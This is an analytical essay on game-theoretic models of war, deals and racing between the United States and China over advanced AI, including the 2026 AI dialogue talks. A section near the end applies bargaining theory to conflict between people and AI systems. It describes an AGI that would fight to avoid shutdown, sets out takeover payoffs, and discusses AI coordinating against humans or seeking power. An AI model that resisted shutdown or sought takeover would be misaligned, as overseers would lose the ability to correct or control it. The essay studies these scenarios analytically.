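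Fighting is the better choice whenever G is above 2. If G is 1.5, peace is worth 1.1 to each side and fighting 1.05. If G is 1,000, peace is worth 400.5 and fighting 500.3. The larger the future prize, the more the winner saves by not having to guard its share. Both sides would do better still if they could promise not to arm, which would raise the value of peace to 500.5 each when G is 1,000, but each may doubt that the other would keep the promise.

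Risk aversion reverses the result. Suppose A and B use Drexler's logarithmic scale and the loser of a war keeps 0.5 units. If G is 1,000, peace is worth 2.6 to each side and fighting only 1.35. Whether abundance makes war more or less likely therefore depends heavily on how risk-averse the rivals' leaders are.

### Insurance against losing the race

Forethought's case for deals between the United States and China is also based on fear of losing. In its model, the winner of the race gets a decisive strategic advantage and 10,000 units of resources, the loser falls back to 1 unit, and both value resources at their base-10 logarithm. Winning is therefore worth 4 and losing 0. If the United States wins with probability p, the race has an expected value of 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China.

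The certainty equivalent of the race is therefore 10^(4p) units for the United States, since the logarithm of that number is 4p, and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China. Neither will accept less than its certainty equivalent, so the surplus left to divide is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

At even odds, each side would accept anything above 100 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. If the United States is 90% likely to win, it would accept anything above 3,981 units and China anything above 2.5, so the surplus is 6,016. At 99%, the thresholds are 9,120 and 1.1, and the surplus is 879. Unless one side is certain to win, some deal is better for both than the race, but the terms get steadily worse for the weaker side as its chances fall.

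Both sides would accept an even split as long as p is between about 8% and 92%. The range is this wide because a split protects the leader from a terrible outcome. If the United States is 90% sure of winning, it still has a 10% chance of ending up with 1 unit, compared with the 10 it has today.

A wide range doesn't determine where the parties will settle. When p is 90%, splitting the surplus equally would give China about 30% of all resources. Nash's solution, which compares the parties' gains in utility instead of units, would give it about 12%.

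Forethought thinks outsiders should also welcome such a deal. A single autocrat with a decisive advantage could permanently impose one set of values on everyone and leave people nowhere else to go. If two powers survived, people could compare their systems, and groups with different moral views could trade with each other.

### How much depends on aversion to risk

Suppose instead that each extra unit of resources is worth the same to a side however many it already has. At even odds, the race is worth 5,000.5 units to each side, so together they need 10,001 units to accept a deal, but a deal would divide only 10,000. There is no surplus at any value of p. A deal can still help if racing would destroy some of the winner's prize. If it would destroy a fifth, the surplus is 1,999 units at every value of p.

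The table compares these cases with an intermediate one, in which each side values resources at their square root.

| How both sides value resources | Surplus when p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm | 9,800 | 6,016 | 879 |
| Square root | 4,900 | 1,763 | 193 |
| Face value | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Face value, and the race destroys a fifth of the prize | 1,999 | 1,999 | 1,999 |

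With the square root, both sides would accept an even split only if p were between about 30% and 70%, so a favourite with a 75% chance would refuse.

It is hard to say which row describes real governments. Forethought notes that people with impartial moral goals may value resources more nearly in proportion to their amount, because a second star can support as many happy lives as the first. A government that wants to spread its system everywhere might think the same way. One that mainly wants to survive and prosper would be closer to the logarithm. The last row matters because it does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. If a race is likely to end in war or in a loss of control over AI, even those most willing to take risks stand to gain from a deal.

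The surplus also depends on how much the loser keeps. A country with a secure nuclear force might keep much more than 1 unit if it lost. Suppose the loser keeps 1,000 units and the winner gets 9,000. With logarithmic values and even odds, each side would then need 3,000 units to sign, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 4,000, because insurance against losing is less valuable when losing is less bad.

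### Deals about the size of the prize

Rivals may be as unsure about how much AI will produce as about who will win. If they differ in how much they dislike risk, they can make another kind of deal. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if resources turn out to be plentiful and 10 if they don't, with even odds. Annie's utility is linear in resources, and Bob's is logarithmic. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if resources are plentiful, and she agrees to give him 8 if they are scarce. Annie's expected holdings rise from 55 to 66. Bob's certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5, because he now has at least 18 units.

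A cautious government could give a bolder one part of its claim on a future boom in return for a guaranteed minimum. Both would gain even if they agreed on how likely the boom was.

Forethought applies the same reasoning to moral uncertainty. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular moral theory is correct, which would make each unit of resources do a hundred times as much good. Ben values his units the same either way. Each will have 50 units, and Ben agrees to give Ava all of his if the theory proves correct, in return for 6 of hers if it doesn't. The deal raises Ava's expected impact, by her own standards, from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings from 50 to 50.4. But Ava can't get more than Ben has, so two powers with equal resources could each at most double what they hold in the situations they care about most. Insurance against losing a race could be worth far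 more to them, since in Forethought's model an even split is worth fifty times as much to each side as a race at even odds.

### Why the leader may prefer to wait

Forethought argues that both sides should make a deal as early as possible. It assumes that they share the same information and revise their estimates of p sensibly as news arrives. Each side then expects tomorrow's p to equal today's on average, because it would already have adjusted its estimate for any change it expected, which makes p what probability theorists call a martingale.

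However, a move in p away from 50% lowers the surplus by more than an equal move toward 50% raises it. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, so the surplus is 8,409. In a month, news will move that chance to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus would be 9,353 at 70% and 6,016 at 90%, an average of 7,685. Waiting for the news therefore reduces the expected surplus by 724.

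Forethought finds that the leader, here the United States, has reason to hold out. Suppose the two sides always split the surplus equally. A deal today would give the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait a month, the United States would get either 6,989 or 5,308, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091, so it prefers to wait. China would get either 3,011 or 4,692, which it values at only 3,759, so it prefers to make the deal today.

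In theory, a side payment solves this problem. China can accept a smaller share in return for an immediate deal. A deal today that gives the United States 6,100 units and China 3,900 leaves both better off than waiting. China gives up nothing it has today, since the payment is a smaller claim on future resources.

A deal signed next month would still divide all 10,000 units, so Forethought overstates the loss from delay when it describes this payment as coming out of surplus that delay would otherwise destroy. Most of the fall in the surplus comes from the leader expecting to get more by refusing. By waiting, the two sides lose only the certainty of fixed terms, which in this example is worth about 150 units in total, roughly a fifth of the 724. A leader that disliked talking to its rival, or that expected to gain prestige from a longer lead, might easily give up its share of that.

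Delay is much more dangerous if the race could end before anyone signs, because a side that has already won no longer needs insurance against losing. This seems a better reason to hurry than the shrinking surplus. If racing leaves less to divide, it also applies to governments that value every unit of resources equally, even though their surplus doesn't change with p.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their regular trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Trump was confident at the time that the United States was ahead. President Xi Jinping then came to Washington for a three-day summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the governments agreed to set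 up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about serious incidents, but did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

Trump refused to go further, saying in remarks reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He estimated the US lead at a year or more, perhaps as much as two, and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

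Under Forethought's model, we would expect a leader holding out for better terms to talk this way. But a leader who wanted no deal at all would talk the same way. Trump was also refusing to slow down or share technology, whereas the deal in the model divides future resources and in principle need not involve sharing technology. Nor can we infer the probability of winning from a lead of a year or two. If the United States valued resources on a logarithmic scale, it would turn down an even split only if it were more than 92% sure of a decisive strategic advantage, and it would want some deal even at 99%. Trump may be that confident, or may care less about the risk of losing than the model assumes. He may also doubt that there is a winner-takes-all prize, or that China would keep its side of any bargain.

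Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a direct line for serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards, he announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said this had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

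The understanding appears in no written statement released after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

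Meanwhile, the United States was trying to extend its lead. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, an American rule took effect restricting how much advanced computing power certain overseas data centres can provide remotely to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot as saying that losing all such access could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. In the model's terms, the United States is trying to raise p while it talks, which would make any later deal favour it more.

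Chinese AI advisers at a forum in Hong Kong also rejected a slowdown, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for more caution on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. But the advisers were open to working with the United States on safety risks.

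The two governments have so far agreed on measures that do not restrict the race. An incident channel could prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding, and human control over major attacks could prevent a war that a machine starts by mistake. If the governments carry them out, these measures are probably Pareto improvements, because both countries would benefit whichever one is ahead, but they give the side that falls behind no insurance against losing.

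### Deciding before people understand the stakes

The main objection to such insurance is that it has to come early. Forethought compares the parties to children, who can't legally take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts because they may not understand what they are giving up. People might sell their claims on future resources because they can't imagine wanting much more than they have, and later think of many uses for those resources. They might also act on moral views they later consider mistaken. If AI does most of the work by then, they won't be able to earn back what they sold.

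Forethought observes that governments also cannot be sure how their values or ways of making decisions will change, especially if their leaders don't fully trust or understand the AI advice they receive. A treaty would also bind citizens and later governments that had no say in it.

Forethought considers a safeguard that would let parties sign a deal only if they can show that they understand it. This might work for individuals, although people already disagree about how strict the standard for consent should be in matters such as organ donation and euthanasia. It is hard to imagine who would test a great power's understanding, or what would happen if it failed the test.

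Another safeguard is to let a judge cancel deals that were unwise when the parties made them. Courts already do this in extreme cases, such as contracts signed under duress. Forethought suggests allowing cancellation on broader grounds, perhaps with a future AI model that the parties agree on as the judge. The judge would have to distinguish a real mistake from the regret of a party that turned out not to need the insurance. Between states, the winner of the race would have the strongest motive to call the deal a mistake and would be best placed to ignore a ruling that upheld the deal. An expiry date is simpler, but it could make the parties renegotiate just when one of them has become much stronger.

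Forethought also suggests restricting how people may use the resources they gain, such as by ruling out weapons, and capping how much anyone can commit, for example at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. All these safeguards would block some good deals along with the bad ones, but two great powers could still get most of the benefit of a deal under a cap. Suppose the United States and China each promise the other a tenth of whatever they end up with. The winner of the race then has about 9,000 units and the loser about 1,000, which is a hundred times what each has today. With logarithmic values and even odds, the promise raises each side's certainty equivalent from 100 units to about 3,000, compared with 5,000 for an even split.

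A small mutual promise would also appeal to a confident leader. The United States would refuse an even split once it was more than about 92% sure of winning, but it would still agree to each side promising the other a tenth until it was more than about 98% sure.

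## Why a shift in power can block a deal both sides prefer

One side in a race to build advanced AI may promise its rival a tenth of all future resources, but if it wins, it may be strong enough to break that promise. A rival that foresees this may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. The political scientist Robert Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be for this commitment problem to cause a war.

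Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same mechanism behind wars between states, civil wars and coups. Two parties have to divide a yearly stream of benefits, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Each can secure a share by fighting, but fighting destroys part of the benefits, and the share each could secure changes over time. In one model that Powell discusses, a poor majority holds power during an economic slump, when the rich could easily stage a coup. The majority is willing to promise years of low taxes to prevent one. But once the slump ends, the rich can no longer threaten a coup, and the majority has no reason to keep taxes low. The rich know this, so they stage the coup during the slump.

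### How a small shift can lead to war

Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 every year, and A is getting stronger. If they fight this year, B wins with probability p. From next year on, that probability is p − s. The winner of a war takes that year's prize and every later one, and fighting reduces B's payoff once, by c. Both sides value a prize next year at d times the same prize today, where the discount factor d is less than 1 and a higher d means more patience.

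A prize of 1 every year is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d) in total, which is 10 if d is 0.9. By fighting now, B can therefore expect

p/(1 − d) − c.

If B waits, A will pay to avoid a war this year, but it can offer no more than the whole of this year's prize. From next year, A only has to give B as much as B could then expect from fighting, which is (p − s)/(1 − d) − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

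1 + d[(p − s)/(1 − d) − c].

B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Collecting the terms in p and c turns this condition into

ds/(1 − d) > 1 − p + (1 − d)c.

The left side is how much B loses in all later years because of the shift. On the right, 1 − p is the most A can give B beyond the share of this year's prize that B would expect from fighting, and (1 − d)c is what B gains by delaying the cost of war by a year.

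If d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 1, the condition becomes 9s > 0.6, so a fall of 7 percentage points in B's chance of winning is enough to make B attack. Fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to B. If B waits, it gets 1 this year and terms worth 3.3 from next year, a total of 1 + 0.9 × 3.3 = 3.97.

Both sides would do better to share the prizes equally than to fight. If A also loses 1 by fighting, each side expects 4 from the war, while an equal share of every prize would be worth 5. A would gladly promise to share equally forever, but from next year B would accept 0.33 a year rather than fight, so A would have no reason to give it more.

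Nobody fights later in this example, because B accepts A's terms. B fears that later peace, in which it gets a third of each prize instead of half. So rivals might fight before one of them has pulled far ahead, even if they would live in peace afterward.

A could solve the problem by giving B several years' prizes in advance, but only if they came in a form that B could keep after A became stronger.

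### What B expects from later bargaining

The calculation assumes that A will drive the hardest possible bargain next year and keep the whole surplus. Powell's own condition makes the opposite assumption, because he wants to know when war is certain. Let W be what A can expect from a war now, W′ what it can expect from a war next year, X what B can expect from a war now, and V the total value of all the prizes. War is then certain if

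dW′ − W > V − (W + X).

The left side measures how much A's prospects in a war improve from one year to the next, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding war now. In the example, V is 10 and W and X are both 4, so the surplus is 2. W′ is 4 + 10s, and the condition holds only if s is above 0.267, which means B's chance of winning has to fall by more than about 27 percentage points.

| Division of the surplus from next year | Fall in B's chance that makes it attack |
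| --- | --- |
| A keeps all of it | 7 points |
| A and B share it equally | 17 points |
| B keeps all of it | 27 points |

If the fall is between 7 and 27 points, whether there is war depends on how generous B expects A to be, so a reputation for moderation might help A avoid war. If the fall is more than 27 points, that reputation would not be enough, because B would need terms so good that A would do better to fight than to offer them.

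### If B would end up with nothing

Suppose instead that A will have a decisive strategic advantage from next year, and that B will get nothing from then on. The inequality for s no longer applies, because it depends on B's threat to fight next year still being worth something. Waiting now gives B at most this year's prize, which is worth 1. Fighting is still worth 5 − c, so B attacks only if c is below 4.

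Losses from war worth two or three years of the whole prize would therefore not deter B, but nuclear retaliation might easily cause losses worth more than four. If nuclear forces are very hard to neutralise, as Fearon argues, a preventive attack is less likely for two reasons. A's weapons could inflict heavy losses on B if it attacked now, and B's own weapons, if they would survive A's rise, would keep B from ending up with nothing.

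The general formula for the limit is p/(1 − d) − 1, so if d is 0.95 instead of 0.9, B will attack at any cost below 9 instead of 4. If d stays at 0.9 but AI is about to make every later prize ten times larger, and a war would leave those prizes intact, the limit rises from 4 to 44.5. This is another way a larger future prize can encourage fighting now.

### Wars that better information would not have prevented

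Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that researchers had relied too heavily on hidden information to explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After years of fighting, each side usually has an accurate idea of the other's strength and determination, so hidden information can hardly explain why they keep fighting.

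His other example is Britain in the 1930s. While British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted, they made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. They became more willing to fight as they grew surer of his aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Better intelligence about a rival's AI could also make a country more willing to fight. Delaney generally favours more transparency but concedes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* that a country might become more worried as it learns more.

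Powell also disputes Fearon's idea that an indivisible prize is a separate cause of war. Two princes who want the same throne could draw lots, with each prince's odds equal to his odds of winning a war, and both would be better off because they would avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser would still have an army and could fight for the throne anyway. Rival states could likewise draw lots to decide which of them builds superintelligence first, but the loser would still have its data centres, and no court could stop it from continuing to build.

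Concessions can cause the same difficulty if they change the balance of power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, which give a military advantage to whoever holds them. A state that gives up such ground is less able to resist the next demand. Likewise, a country that gives up advanced chips to settle one dispute has less to bargain with in the next.

### Bargaining over power itself

A's promises aren't credible because A will later be strong enough to break them, so an obvious solution is for A to give up some of its future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) asks why rising states would not do this. In its model, states bargain over both the prize and the resources that decide who would win a war. Chadefaux proves that war never happens in this model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

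Suppose B's chance of winning will fall by 30 percentage points unless A limits its forces. War is then certain and worth 4 to each side. Now suppose A limits its forces so that B's chance falls by only 6 points, and gives B all of this year's prize. This deal is worth 4.06 to B and 5.94 to A. B doesn't have to trust A's intentions, because A will lack the strength to demand more.

States have often made agreements of this kind. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy that would have overtaken Britain's, and Japan was expanding its fleet too. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the powers' fleets, which Chadefaux says involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential for war, under a common authority. In 1772, after Russian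 victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, Austria received part of Poland as compensation. This preserved the balance between the great powers, but it was not a Pareto improvement because it left the Poles worse off.

Chadefaux identifies several ways such bargaining can fail. Some capabilities can't be divided into small concessions. A first nuclear weapon, for example, changes a state's position all at once, so the state may be able to offer only too much or too little. States also can't hand back knowledge, training or experience. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because a state needs material resources as well as knowledge to win a war, and it can always give up more of those resources.

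This reply works fairly well for AI, because even the best algorithms need chips, and inspectors can count chips much as they once counted battleships. But better algorithms let the same chips do more. A limit that holds B's losses to 6 points this year might allow 15 next year, so the parties would have to keep tightening it.

A harder case is a resource that produces wealth as well as power. Battleships are useful mainly for fighting, but a data centre used to design weapons can also be used to design medicines. Chadefaux suggests that China might not be willing to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. He shows that with such resources, bargaining can fail if the rising state is less patient than the declining one, because the rising state cares too much about what it would have to give up now. He suspects that the most dangerous combination is a rising democracy, whose leaders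 need quick results, and a declining autocracy. If the American lead in AI is growing, the United States and China fit this description. He warns, however, that nobody can observe a government's patience directly.

### Shifts that a rival cannot see

In Powell's model, A simply grows stronger, as a country does when its economy grows faster than its rival's. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments choose to make. If B can see A investing, it can threaten to attack before the investment makes A stronger, and A will not invest. David Lake, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, explains that the threat works because an investment in their model improves a state's chance of victory only after a delay, which gives its rival time to act.

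Using the earlier numbers, suppose A can start a programme that will cut B's chance of winning from 50% to 20% next year. If B sees the programme, it attacks, and A gets 4. If A doesn't start the programme and the two share every prize equally, A gets 5. A therefore doesn't start it, and neither side fights.

Now suppose A could run the programme in secret. Attacking is still worth 4 to B. Waiting is worth 5 if there is no programme, but only 1.4 if there is one, because B would get half of this year's prize and then much worse terms. B does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 28%, so it may start a war against a rival that probably has no programme. If war reduced B's payoff by 3 instead of 1, B would have to be two-thirds sure there was a programme before attacking made sense.

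Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified partly by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Iran, which has always said that its nuclear programme is peaceful. Iran would say this whether or not it was true, so rivals learn very little from its assurances.

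AI development falls between the two cases. Rivals would have some warning of a shift that depended on building large data centres, but much less warning of a shift that came from a better algorithm. Delaney thinks spies inside a rival's leading project could give a government a decent idea of what it was doing. But a government that suspects its spies are missing something is in B's position, and the threshold in the example is only 28%.

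### Could AI shift power fast enough?

Powell doubts that economic growth alone shifts power quickly enough to cause war in this way, though he admits that realistic numbers are hard to choose for such a simple model. Suppose the two sides' economies start equal, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output. If A grows by 5% a year and B by 2%, B's chance falls by 0.7 points in the first year, a tenth of the 7-point threshold. A would have to grow by about a third in one year to reach the threshold.

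No large economy grows that fast today, but some forecasts for AI are roughly that high. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Military power could also shift much faster than output if AI produced a new weapon or a way to disable existing ones.

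The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because it limits what A can offer. If the shift happens over a month, A can offer B only a month's prize in compensation. With the same yearly discounting, B would attack if its chance of winning was about to fall by just over half a percentage point in a month.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless conclude that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. They set out a framework of variables that affect the pressure for a preventive attack, apply it to AGI, and examine three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to war. They find war more likely if a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to stop a rival from gaining one.

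One reason for this difference, in the model, is that a state that already has a monopoly expects to win nearly all of this year's prize, so its rival has little left to offer. If B now has a 90% chance of winning, a fall of just over 2 percentage points in that chance is enough to make it attack, compared with about 9 points if it has a 30% chance. A monopolist may also expect a war to do it less damage.

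The risk of an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI, a lesson the newsletter Import AI draws from *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the version of the paper published by the research organisation RAND. Advisers who persuade officials that AI will transform the world may make an attack more likely, but keeping officials uninformed could leave them unprepared. In the model, the risk also depends on the size and speed of the shift in power, the cost of an attack and its chance of success, and whether the parties can agree to limit the shift.

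Delaney considers the risk of war significant, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage would have to rely on the rival's goodwill. One reader replied that even if only one country had superintelligence, it would have less than a 10% chance of gaining such an advantage, and that other governments would be sceptical too. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and to seem to rivals more like the gradual spread of computers through the armed forces than like the invention of nuclear weapons. If so, B might never notice a moment when it had to act.

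Rendall and colleagues are more worried. They note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, which would reduce the shift in power. But a state that is falling behind might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. This would make the state more dangerous to attack, but also make an accidental war more likely. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and recommend that the United States avoid provoking it into doing so.

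The low estimate seems right for a deliberate, full-scale attack by one nuclear power on another, since the attacker would have to accept retaliation to prevent a loss that might never come. It is less reassuring about attacks on states without nuclear weapons, or about more limited attacks, such as sabotaging a data centre, which a government might be willing to do even if it would never start a nuclear war over one.

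### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace. They describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals could disable the project, and a state that knows this has little reason to try. They say that this situation may soon exist between the major powers, and that describing it is not the same as advocating attacks. They contrast their approach with earlier calls for one country to seize a monopoly on superintelligence.

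Threatened sabotage is the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's theory, where nobody invests because everyone would see it and respond, so it needs the same conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a system would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and had enough ability to disrupt it. States could deliberately improve both. The response could range from covert interference to open attack, though the threat alone might be enough to restrain countries.

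Unlike the war in the model, sabotage usually delays a shift in power rather than settling the dispute. Suppose A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and B, which now gets half of each prize, can use sabotage to delay this by three years. The delay is worth 1.22 to B today. A could offer B the other half of this year's prize, worth 0.5, to refrain. B therefore does better with sabotage than with the offer if its losses from sabotage, including any retaliation, are less than 0.72. B faces the same choice again three years later.

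The threat works only if A believes that B would find sabotage worthwhile. If A could retaliate hard enough to raise B's loss from sabotage above 0.72, the threat would not be credible. A could then go ahead, but misjudging B could lead to the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise further objections to deterrence in *Against racing to AGI*. Deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be some who haven't heard of it. Chips and algorithms will keep improving, so any balance is likely to be temporary. A balance that lasted for years might make AI itself more dangerous. Each side would want systems that strongly favoured it and could police its rivals, and training AI for this could encourage the AI to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that an unrestrained race would also risk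 escalation, so these objections do not show that racing would be safer.

Other critics want to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy would strengthen the American AI industry against disruption and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Under MAIM, a project that can survive sabotage is harder to deter. But resilience would also give a country less to fear from a rival's success, and so less reason to attack.

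How well these approaches work will depend on how sure rivals are about the future. Patell and Guest think that promises of restraint would be hard to make credible to a state that was very confident the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. Such promises might be enough for a state that was only worried about that outcome.

The most useful part of MAIM may be its requirement that rivals be able to see each other's projects, which could also help them reach an agreement. The threat to attack those projects is riskier, because nobody has defined which ones would justify an attack, and an ordinary commercial training run could look much like a bid for dominance.

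### When one of the parties is an AI system

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems. It considers systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level abilities. It focuses on that level because much weaker systems would pose little danger, while much stronger ones would lose almost nothing by fighting and so would have little reason to bargain.

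One objection is that AI systems have no government to fight a war or make peace. Goldstein replies that they could act together without one, for instance by voting online, pooling money through digital payments or building very large companies. Most wars today are civil wars, in which only one side needs to control a state.

The commitment problem could be especially severe with advanced AI. AI systems become more capable as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may learn to improve themselves. People would be in B's position. An AI system might offer to share control on terms that everyone preferred to a conflict, but a far more capable version could later demand terms better for itself. People who foresaw this would have a reason to shut the system down while they still could.

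The system might foresee that too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the result as a game in which people either trust an AGI or try to shut it down, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. People do best if they trust it and it cooperates, and worst if they trust it and it fights. If people trust it, the AGI does best by cooperating, as long as it has nothing to gain from fighting. But fighting becomes more attractive if it expects them to try to shut it down.

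Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to people, a shutdown 0 and a takeover −100. People should shut the AGI down if they think it is more than 9% likely to fight. If the AGI knows they are close to this threshold, it has more reason to fight, which gives people more reason to shut it down.

Goldstein adds that such a war might be unusually hard to limit. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare cities, respect a border or treat prisoners decently, because each side has cities, borders and soldiers of its own. AI systems may have none of these, so the two sides would lack obvious limits to agree on.

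The analogy with states has limits. Engineers can try to give AI systems goals that don't conflict with ours, which no state can do to its rivals. If they succeed, there may be nothing to fight over. AI systems might also disagree with one another as much as with people, in which case "people against AI" would misdescribe the conflict.

Goldstein's proposals include a cap on how much AI capabilities may increase. In the earlier example, a cap would keep each year's shift below 7 points. This resembles Chadefaux's solution, except that the people who fear the shift also control the training that causes it, at least for now, so they could impose a cap without the AI systems' agreement. They would still need one another's agreement, because a developer that observed the cap while its competitors ignored it would fall behind, even if nobody attacked it.

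## Why rivals may race into a disaster they all want to avoid

A and B could destroy each other without either attacking. Each might skimp on safety to finish first, and the AI that one of them builds might then escape human control. Both know in advance that they would lose everything if this happened. Formal models of the race disagree about whether a large enough shared danger would make them slow down.

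### Two games that look alike

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that a small change in the numbers can turn one kind of race into another. Two countries each choose between restraint (developing AGI at an ordinary pace) and racing (going faster by spending less on reducing risk). Suppose the country that gets AGI first gains 10, and the other gains 2 because it can still use the technology. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to be first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to 25%. If either races, both lose c because of the added risk of accidents, misuse or war.

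The table gives the expected payoffs when c is 1, with A's payoff first.

| c = 1 | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. So both race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

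If c is 3, the payoffs change as follows.

| c = 3 | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game, in which each country does best by matching its rival's choice to restrain or race. Mutual restraint now needs no enforcement, because neither side gains by breaking it. But A should restrain only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so two countries that both want restraint may still race out of mistrust.

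Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so racing brings an expected gain of 2. If the shared loss, c, is greater than 2, it outweighs this gain and the dilemma disappears.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage has a motive to race. But on the same assumption, a race would make great-power war, loss of control and the erosion of liberal democracy more likely. A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that shared risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

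Even in the prisoner's dilemma, both countries can sometimes keep holding back if they choose again every year and each threatens to race from then on if the other does. Suppose neither gets any payoff until AGI arrives. With c = 1, a country that starts racing gets 7 if AGI arrives that year and expects 5 if it doesn't, compared with 6 if both keep holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice only if AGI is more than 50% likely to arrive that year, so the threat deters racing until AGI is close. The threat also fails if a country can race without its rival noticing.

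### The 2016 model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Teams give up more safety when their abilities are close and when they are more hostile to each other. Adding teams tends to raise the risk. Information about rivals can raise it too, because a team that knows its rival is just behind has more reason to hurry.

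In this model, a disaster is never worse for a team than total defeat by its worst enemy. This assumption may match how some leaders feel, but it excludes leaders who fear extinction more than defeat. Later models allow for disasters of any severity.

### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an unlimited disaster may not slow the race. Two sides are close to deploying AGI, and the first to deploy is the leader. The model uses five quantities:

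- V is the value of AGI if it works safely.
- I is the leader's cost of developing and deploying it.
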